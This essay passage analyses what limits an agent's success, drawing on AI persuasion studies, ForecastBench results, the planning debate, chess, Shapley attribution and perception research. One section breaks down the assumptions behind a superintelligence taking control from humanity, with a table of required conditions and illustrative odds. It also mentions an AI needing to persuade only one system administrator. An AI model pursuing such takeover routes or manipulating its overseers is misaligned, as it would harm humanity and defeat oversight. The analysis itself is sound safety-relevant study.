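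*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence that AI's success at persuading people in experiments carries over to the real world, although every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This is a good reason to doubt that AI has transformed mass persuasion so far. It is weaker evidence about secret campaigns, which are meant to go unnoticed, or about an AI that needs to persuade only one system administrator.

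None of these experiments tests Narayanan and Kapoor's actual prediction very well. Changing a survey answer requires no sacrifice. Hackenburg and colleagues ran one experiment with real money, in which people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. But people often give to charity willingly, and a few pence is a small sacrifice. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, lists their predictions on persuasion and forecasting among those that events have falsified or soon will. AI has already beaten trained people at changing opinions in text conversations, but whether it can beat them at persuading people to act seriously against their own interests remains open.

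Persuasion and manipulation may have different limits. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, describes persuasion as giving people reasons that they can examine and reject, while manipulation uses deception to bypass that process. An AI with a strong case may only need to present the facts patiently, but one trying to get someone to do something disastrous has to hide the consequences or find a person willing to accept them.

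### Forecasting human events

Forecasting ability is easier to measure, because predictions can be checked against what happens. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) accepts that uncertainty limits how far ahead anyone can see, but argues that people may be far from this limit. His main evidence comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, where the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, predicted political events more accurately than intelligence analysts who could read classified reports.

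The analysts had more information, so they must have used it less well or spent less effort on it. Superforecasters also predicted events 300 days away better than other volunteers predicted events 100 days away. If people can differ this much, a machine may be able to do even better. Sotala notes that human mental simulations typically handle about three causes and six steps, while computer models can include thousands of variables.

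Some events may be impossible for anyone to forecast. Sotala cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who argue that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the 20th century would have been very different, but nobody could have worked out how. An agent can still respond well to such surprises. Tetlock argues that even if superforecasters could not have foreseen the attacks of September 11, 2001, they could have predicted many of the consequences, such as whether the United States would threaten the Taliban.

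ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI models with superforecasters. It asks about events that have not yet happened, so no model can have read the answers. The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In results from October 2025, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. Forecasters who always gave the actual outcome a probability of 72% and 68%, respectively, would get roughly the same scores.

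Models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and the institute projected that they would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2025 to January 2028. On that trend, AI would by now be about as good as superforecasters, which would not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. Competition results are similar. In the summer of 2025, a system from the start-up Mantic came eighth in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants.

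It is unclear how much further AI could improve, because nobody knows the best possible score and it can't be inferred from existing scores alone. If the available information supports at best a 91% forecast for each event, even a perfectly rational forecaster will score 0.91 × 0.09, or about 0.08, on average. Superforecasters would then already be at the limit, and only new information could improve their scores. If the same information could support near-certainty, they could still improve a lot.

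### Could a planner run an economy?

Economists had a similar dispute in the 20th century about whether a central planner could replace markets. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that without market prices, a socialist state could not tell which uses of its resources were worthwhile. In the 1930s Oskar Lange replied that planners could set prices by trial and error. For example, suppose people would buy 120 − 10p loaves at price p and bakeries would produce 10p. At a price of 4, people want 80 loaves but bakeries produce only 40, so the planner raises the price. At 8 there is a surplus of 40, so the planner lowers it. At 6, people want 60 loaves and bakeries produce 60. The planner finds this price by watching for shortages and surpluses, without knowing either formula.

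In a 1967 essay, Lange wrote that a computer could solve the planner's equations in less than a second, and he described the market as a computing device from the pre-electronic age.

Lange had a point about the calculation itself. Solving n linear equations by the standard method takes about ⅔ × n^3 operations. For an economy with a million products, that is about 7 × 10^17 operations, which an Nvidia H100 could perform in around 11 minutes if memory and precision were no obstacle. Real economies are not linear, and a plan for several years would be much larger, but computation has become far cheaper since Lange's time.

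But those million equations could contain up to a trillion coefficients, and someone would have to supply them. This was the core of Friedrich Hayek's argument in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Much of the knowledge an economy needs is spread among millions of people, each of whom knows about a particular machine, customer or half-empty ship. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise, even if they don't know what caused the shortage. People could not report everything they know to a planner, because some of it is skill they can't put into words and much of it soon goes out of date.

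Hayek later described competition as a way of discovering facts that nobody knows beforehand. No survey can establish exactly how many people will buy a product that does not exist yet. Someone has to make it and try to sell it, so the speed at which people can run such trials partly limits what a planner can know.

A superintelligence could use sensors, sales records and conversations with workers to collect far more of this knowledge than the planners of Hayek's time could. It could also use markets itself, for example by buying steel without knowing how to run a steelworks. Hayek's argument therefore gives more reason to doubt that an AI could direct a whole economy than to doubt that it could become powerful within one.

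### What a takeover argument assumes

Arguments that a superintelligence could take control from humanity combine several assumptions, which depend on different limits.

| Assumption | Limit it depends on |
|---|---|
| Some course of action open to the AI leads to control | Physical |
| The AI can learn enough about people and their defences | Information |
| It can find a workable plan in time | Computation and intelligence |
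| It outperforms its opponents, including people who use other AI systems | The same limits on both sides |
| It can keep itself running without human cooperation | Physical and information |

The best possible text message is relevant only to the first assumption. Chaos is relevant mainly to the second, and it rules out plans that need precise predictions of distant events. The persuasion experiments support the fourth assumption for short text conversations, where extra speed gives AI a clear lead. Hayek's argument is relevant to the last, because an AI that removed people would lose the workers who use their unwritten knowledge to keep power stations and chip factories running. It would have to acquire that knowledge first or keep those people working.

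Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal targets the first assumption. An AI without access to money, weapons or networks may be able to gain control only through people. Every tool people give it opens other routes, so the case for takeover does not depend on superhuman persuasion. An AI also does not have to outwit people who are willing to help it.

An argument that an AI would take over also depends on an assumption about its goals, since an AI that could seize power might not want to. Its goals are a separate question from the four limits.

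Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five assumptions in the table has an 80% chance of holding for a particular route. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 33%. With three independent routes that each have this chance, the chance that at least one works is about 70%. But the routes may share a weakness. For example, all three could fail together if the AI cannot outperform defenders who have equally good AI systems. Adding routes would then help much less than if they were independent.

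## How the cases compare, and how to tell which limit binds

An AI that tried to take over the world would run into all four limits. In narrower tasks, one or two limits usually matter most, and which ones depends on the task.

| Case | What usually binds | What people can vary alone | What can replace what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Computation and intelligence | The program, the computer, the starting pieces | A better program replaces a faster computer; skill replaces missing pieces if the opponent errs |
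| Codes and open problems | Information for a one-time pad; computation or intelligence for short keys and proofs | The key, the computer, the method | A stolen key replaces a search; a better method replaces computation; nothing replaces a missing pad |
| Weather | Information about the starting state | In simulations, the starting state and the model | Learned models replace computation |
| Laws of physics from a video | Information | In simulated worlds, the data and the network's design | Better design replaces some data; nothing replaces a decisive experiment |
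| Medicine | Computation and intelligence for a protein's shape; information for a drug's effects | The program, the number of patients, the length of a trial | Old measurements replace computation; many more patients replace a longer trial |
| Maxwell's demon | Physics | The accuracy of measurement, the speed of erasure | Information replaces energy until the demon has to erase its memory |
| AI research | Disputed: computing power or skilled thinking | Very little, outside the companies | Disputed: estimates of the elasticity run from about 0 to 2.58 |
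| Human society | Information about people; physical access | In experiments, the speed and length of messages | Feedback replaces prediction; tools replace persuasion |

A better program and more computation can often stand in for each other. Missing observations are much harder to replace.

### Are the limits separable?

The limits are conceptually distinct only once we have decided what counts as part of the agent and which possible worlds to average over. Human vision shows why it matters where we draw the agent's boundary. *An image reconstruction framework for characterizing initial visual encoding* lists the ways the eye loses information before the brain can use it. The optics blur the image, the light-sensitive cells sample it only at certain points, and their signals are noisy. If the agent is the brain, it lacks the lost information, but if the agent is the whole person and the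 observation is the light entering the eye, the person had that information and processed it badly.

Experimenters can often vary the limits one at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a swap like those in chess. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider ran new programs for SAT, the general version of the switch-setting problem 3-SAT, on old computers, and old programs on new computers. Programs from 2019 on computers from 1999 solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s on computers from 2019. Such swaps are harder when one limit controls another. For example, a drug trial yields information only as fast as the disease progresses.

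The combined effect of relaxing several limits is usually larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects. A faster computer and a newer chess program together add more than the sum of their separate gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for improvements to small language models. Multiplying the computational savings measured for each improvement alone predicted that the improved design would need 21.7 times less computation than an LSTM, an older type of network. It needed only 7.9 times less, so their savings partly overlapped.

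Gundlach and colleagues also found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about eightfold to 29-fold as they required more accurate predictions, which take more computation. To estimate growth in "effective compute", a common measure of progress, Genewein and colleagues multiply yearly growth in computing per dollar (1.5-fold), spending (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (threefold), and round the result down to tenfold. This calculation treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips. But if the results of Gundlach and colleagues hold at larger scales, much of the efficiency gain appeared only because the stock of chips was also growing.

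Historical records rarely let us separate the effects of different limits. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to 231 language models and estimated that, every 8.4 months, better algorithms halve the computation needed to reach a given performance, but their 95% confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The interval is wide partly because companies adopted better algorithms and bigger computers in the same years. Ho and colleagues also could not tell whether newer models needed less data because the data were better, which would ease an information limit, or because the models used the data better, which would ease an intelligence limit.

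### Credit depends on the order

When effects are not additive, dividing the credit requires a rule. In the safe example, the note and the extra computation together raise the chance of success by 99 percentage points, but whichever comes first adds nothing and the second adds all 99. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) finds the same problem in banks' loss forecasts, where changing the inputs in any order divides the total exactly, but different orders give different divisions.

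The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation, avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them:

share of a factor = average, over all orders, of what it adds when its turn comes

For the safe, this gives the note and the computation (0 + 99)/2 = 49.5 points each. But there is also a shortcut that makes the long multiplication unnecessary. Counting the insight behind it as a third factor gives six orders:

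| Order | Note | Computation | Insight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note, computation, insight | 0 | 99 | 0 |
| Note, insight, computation | 0 | 0 | 99 |
| Computation, note, insight | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Computation, insight, note | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Insight, note, computation | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Insight, computation, note | 99 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 66 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

The note's share has risen from 49.5 to 66, although the safe and the note are the same as before. Computation and insight can substitute for each other, so they share credit, but neither can replace the note. Adding the drill as a fourth factor makes the shares 57.75 for the drill, 24.75 for the note, and 8.25 each for computation and insight. The shares therefore depend on how one defines the limits. Someone could make information look more important by counting computation and insight separately, or less important by adding the drill.

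Another natural rule is to split each interaction equally among the factors involved. *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that this always gives the Shapley value. So if one study uses this rule and another uses the Shapley value, their agreement adds no support for the shares they report.

In the chess comparison of Rebel 6 and Stockfish 8, the new program and a modern computer together add 887 rating points. The computer adds 274 of these (31%) if it is introduced before the new program and 432 (49%) if it is introduced after. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 353 points, or 40% of the total gain.

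Using Shapley values, Ho and colleagues attribute 60–95% of the progress of language models to scaling, meaning larger models and more data, and 5–40% to better algorithms. For the progress from a 2012 network to GPT-3, they attribute 49% to model size, 32% to data and 19% to algorithms. They count data as part of scaling because training on more data takes more computation. But data are also information, so the 32% could instead be attributed to information.

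The shares also depend on the choice of units. Those above refer to how well the models predicted text. Ho and colleagues also estimate that between 2014 and 2023 better algorithms had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in computation, while computation itself grew about a millionfold. In powers of ten, that is 4.3 and 6, which gives algorithms 42% of the combined growth. Algorithms had a larger share in image recognition than in text prediction, even by the Shapley method. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found them roughly as important as computing power, whose share was mostly between 30% and 55%.

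### One question or many?

The division between computation and intelligence also depends on which problems the agent has to solve. This resembles the reference-class problem in statistics, where a single case belongs to many classes and its probability depends on which class one uses.

Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts a message encrypted with 128-bit AES and cannot read it. The eavesdropper scores 1 for reading a message and 0 for failing. If this is the only message in the class, the best program for the eavesdropper's laptop prints the 16-byte key and takes no time to run, so V3 is 1 and the whole shortfall counts as a lack of intelligence. The same is true of a thousand fixed messages, because a thousand keys fit in 16 kilobytes. But if the message could use any of the 2^128 keys, no laptop could store more than a tiny fraction of them. The table is based on the assumption that no method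 is much faster than trying keys one by one.

| Messages in the class | V2 | V3 | V4 | Computation gap | Intelligence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed message | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A thousand fixed messages | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Any message, with any key | 1 | About 0 | 0 | About 1 | About 0 |

The information gap can vanish in the same way, for example if the class contains only days when the army attacks from the north.

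It would be strange to call the eavesdropper unintelligent for not running a program that prints a key nobody had told them. A sensible class therefore includes all the situations that the agent's designer could not tell apart when writing the program. Such a class is easy to define for codes, because the sender picks the key at random, but much harder to define for an open mathematical problem. A program that printed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have run on any home computer of the 1990s, so for that one problem only intelligence was missing. Over a broad class of similar conjectures, part of the shortfall would be a computation limit, but nobody has a natural way to choose those conjectures or decide how much each should count.

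Russell and Subramanian accept that for a single decision in a single situation, bounded optimality reduces to finding the best deliberation for that decision. Their letter-sorting machine shows how much the choice of class can change the verdict. With a deadline known to fall after six seconds, running the two-second rule first loses 0.3. Now suppose that the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. A program that runs the rules in order of length has finished only the two-second rule if the deadline falls between 2 and 7 seconds, and also the five-second rule if it falls later. Its average score is:

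0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25

No other order of the rules does better. The intelligence gap has fallen from 0.3 to zero, although the program and the machine have not changed.

### A procedure for finding the binding limit

Because of these difficulties, it is often more useful to ask what would improve the outcome than to ask what share of the failure each limit caused. After fixing the agent, the score and the class of problems, one can try the following changes:

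1. Supply the missing facts. These should be observations, not conclusions, because a conclusion also saves the agent computation.
2. Add computation, with the same program and the same facts.
3. Substitute a better solver on the same computer.
4. Add tools, or more time to act.
5. Try the changes in pairs.

Trying each change alone takes four tests, and trying them in pairs takes another six. For an agent at the safe with no note, little computation and no shortcut, only the drill helps on its own, but testing pairs shows that the note can help too. Someone who tested only single changes would conclude that information didn't matter. Stopping at pairs can lead to the same kind of mistake if success needs three changes at once.

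As in the drill example, better tools can help even when the physical limit was not the obstacle. The test for the physical limit is whether any sequence of actions with the present tools would have worked.

How much extra computation helps also depends on the program using it. Genewein and colleagues note that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Extra computation may therefore help a good program even when it does nothing for a poor one.

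It is also hard to change only one factor at a time. Replacing an old solver with a neural network trained on thousands of past measurements may add facts as well as skill, because the network carries information from those measurements. Changing an input can also improve the result by cancelling a fault elsewhere, as happened in the 30-day weather forecasts. Repeating the test with a different solver helps to detect such cancellation.

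### Ideal observers

Researchers who study perception have long compared people with an ideal observer, a calculation of the best performance possible with the signal available. It corresponds to V2. Dubois, Poeppel and Pelli (2013), in *Seeing and Hearing a Word*, measured the faintest signals that people could recognise in noise and defined efficiency as:

efficiency = energy the ideal observer needs ÷ energy the person needs

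People detect a simple striped pattern or a short tone with about 20% efficiency, so they need about five times as much signal energy as the ideal observer. They identify words with about 1% efficiency, so they need about a hundred times as much. In both cases the signal contains enough information, and people fall short because of how they use it.

Dubois and colleagues attribute the low figure for words to the way people combine a word's parts. The ideal observer needs no more total energy for a long word than for a short one, but earlier experiments with printed words found that people need about 87% more when the number of letters doubles. However, people combine sight and hearing well. By the formula that Dubois and colleagues fitted, spreading a word across both senses instead of presenting it to one raises the total energy needed by only about 18%.

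This places the loss below V2 but doesn't divide it between computation and intelligence. Nobody can separate the two by running a different program on the same brain, as chess programmers can by running a new program on an old computer. Researchers can at least find out where the loss occurs. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains that the analysis can be applied to a whole organism or to a single stage of processing. For example, Horace Barlow and colleagues calculated how well an ideal detector could do with the light that the eye's receptors absorbed, and compared this with the responses of nerve cells further along in the retina.

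Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, went further and divided the shortfall into parts. Thirty people looked at four tilted ellipses and judged whether one of them was a target. Targets tended to lean clockwise and the others anticlockwise. In most versions of the task the two ranges of tilt overlapped, so even someone who measured every angle perfectly would sometimes have been wrong. The ellipses appeared either for 67 milliseconds or until the person responded.

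On average, people fell 18.1% short of an ideal observer with equally noisy vision. Stengård and van den Berg then compared them with an ideal observer whose vision had no noise, which let them estimate how much of the total loss came from noise and how much from faulty processing:

| Viewing time | Loss from noisy vision | Loss from faulty processing |
|---|---|---|
| Brief | 73% | 27% |
| Unlimited | 7.4% | 92.6% |

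People's distance from the ideal observer with the same noise was similar in both conditions, at 19.2% and 16.6%. Faulty processing made up a larger share of the loss with longer viewing because the extra time removed most of the noise, which made the total loss smaller. The table therefore doesn't show that people reason worse when they have more time to look.

Stengård and van den Berg could not separate the faulty processing into random errors in the brain's calculations and mistaken beliefs about the task, because the two had almost the same effect on people's answers in simulations. Their estimate of the total shortfall was also uncertain. It fell from 18.1% to 11.7% when they dropped their assumptions about plausible levels of noise and inattention, mainly because random guessing then accounted for more of the errors in the fitted model.

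### Errors in machine learning

In machine learning it is easier to change the data, the program and the computing time separately. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the error of a learning program into three parts. Suppose that a program predicts house prices from floor area and considers only straight lines, although the true relationship is curved. Even the best straight line has some approximation error. The program has seen only a sample of sales, so the line that fits them best is not quite the best line for all houses, and the difference is the estimation error. If the program stops before it has found the line that best fits its sample, it adds an optimisation error. Then:

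excess error = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

The excess is measured from the best possible prediction given the floor area, which still has some error because houses of the same size sell for different prices.

Estimation error corresponds roughly to a lack of information, optimisation error to a lack of computation, and approximation error to a lack of intelligence. The correspondence is only rough because the designer's choices affect several of these errors at once. Allowing curves as well as straight lines reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error and takes more computing time. A designer with few examples may therefore be right to choose straight lines, in which case the approximation error is partly a result of missing information.

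Bottou and Bousquet call a problem small-scale if the binding limit is the number of examples, and large-scale if it is computing time. A problem with a billion examples is therefore still small-scale if the computer has time to process them all as thoroughly as needed, because more computing time would not help as more examples would.

When time is the constraint, the best solver may be one that does poorly by other measures. Standard gradient descent goes through all the examples before each small correction to the model, while stochastic gradient descent makes a correction after each example. To make the optimisation error ten times smaller, the standard method needs only a fixed number of extra passes through the data, but the stochastic method needs about ten times as many corrections. The stochastic method is therefore a poor way to find an exact fit, but fitting a limited sample exactly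 does little to improve predictions, and the time saved can be used to process more examples. Bottou and Bousquet show that, of the methods they compared, stochastic ones are the worst at optimisation but the best at predicting new cases when training time is limited.

Ho and colleagues start from a similar formula for language models:

prediction error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the size of the model, D is the amount of training data, and A, B, α and β are constants. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. Subtracting E from a model's error should show how much improvement is still possible, but E is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues mostly set it to zero, because they could not determine it from their data and it made little difference to their estimates of progress, whereas Gundlach and colleagues subtracted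 1.9 for their own data. A model with an error of 2.4 would have 2.4 left to gain if E were zero, but only 0.5 if E were 1.9. Even a well-measured E might not be a true information limit, since a different kind of model could find patterns that this kind misses.

### Six limits on a superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six fundamental limits on any superintelligence. Most of them fit the four limits on an agent, though not one to one:

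| Limit in Genewein and colleagues | Examples | Closest of the four limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | The speed of light, the energy needed to erase a bit | Physical and computation |
| Real time | Experiments on organisms or economies that no simulation can replace | Information, at a speed that physics sets |
| Physical manipulation | Impossible arrangements of matter; the time and energy that building takes | Physical |
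| Ignorance, observability and controllability | Incomplete knowledge, measurements of finite precision | Information, and physical where control is the problem |
| Complexity theory | Problems that take too many steps | Computation |
| Logic | Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the halting problem | Computation, though no finite amount would be enough |

None of the six is an intelligence limit, because the list is meant to hold however good the system's program is. Genewein and colleagues admit that the list does not easily show whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the pre-industrial climate and biodiversity.

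To tell whether a limit rules out a feat, we also have to know what the feat requires. We know this for a message encrypted with a one-time pad, which can be read only with the pad. For a brain simulation, Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy for each erased bit, but nobody knows how many bits the simulation would have to process. The number would be far larger if every molecule mattered than if a rough description of each neuron were enough. Nobody knows how many experiments a cure for ageing would need either, or how many of them would have to wait for the results of others.

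Splitting a feat into parts can give firmer answers than the general list. Removing carbon dioxide from the air mostly takes energy, equipment and time. Bringing back an extinct species also takes information about its genes. If the species left no DNA and an agent cannot infer from its living relatives what was distinctive about it, no amount of computation or intelligence could restore it exactly.
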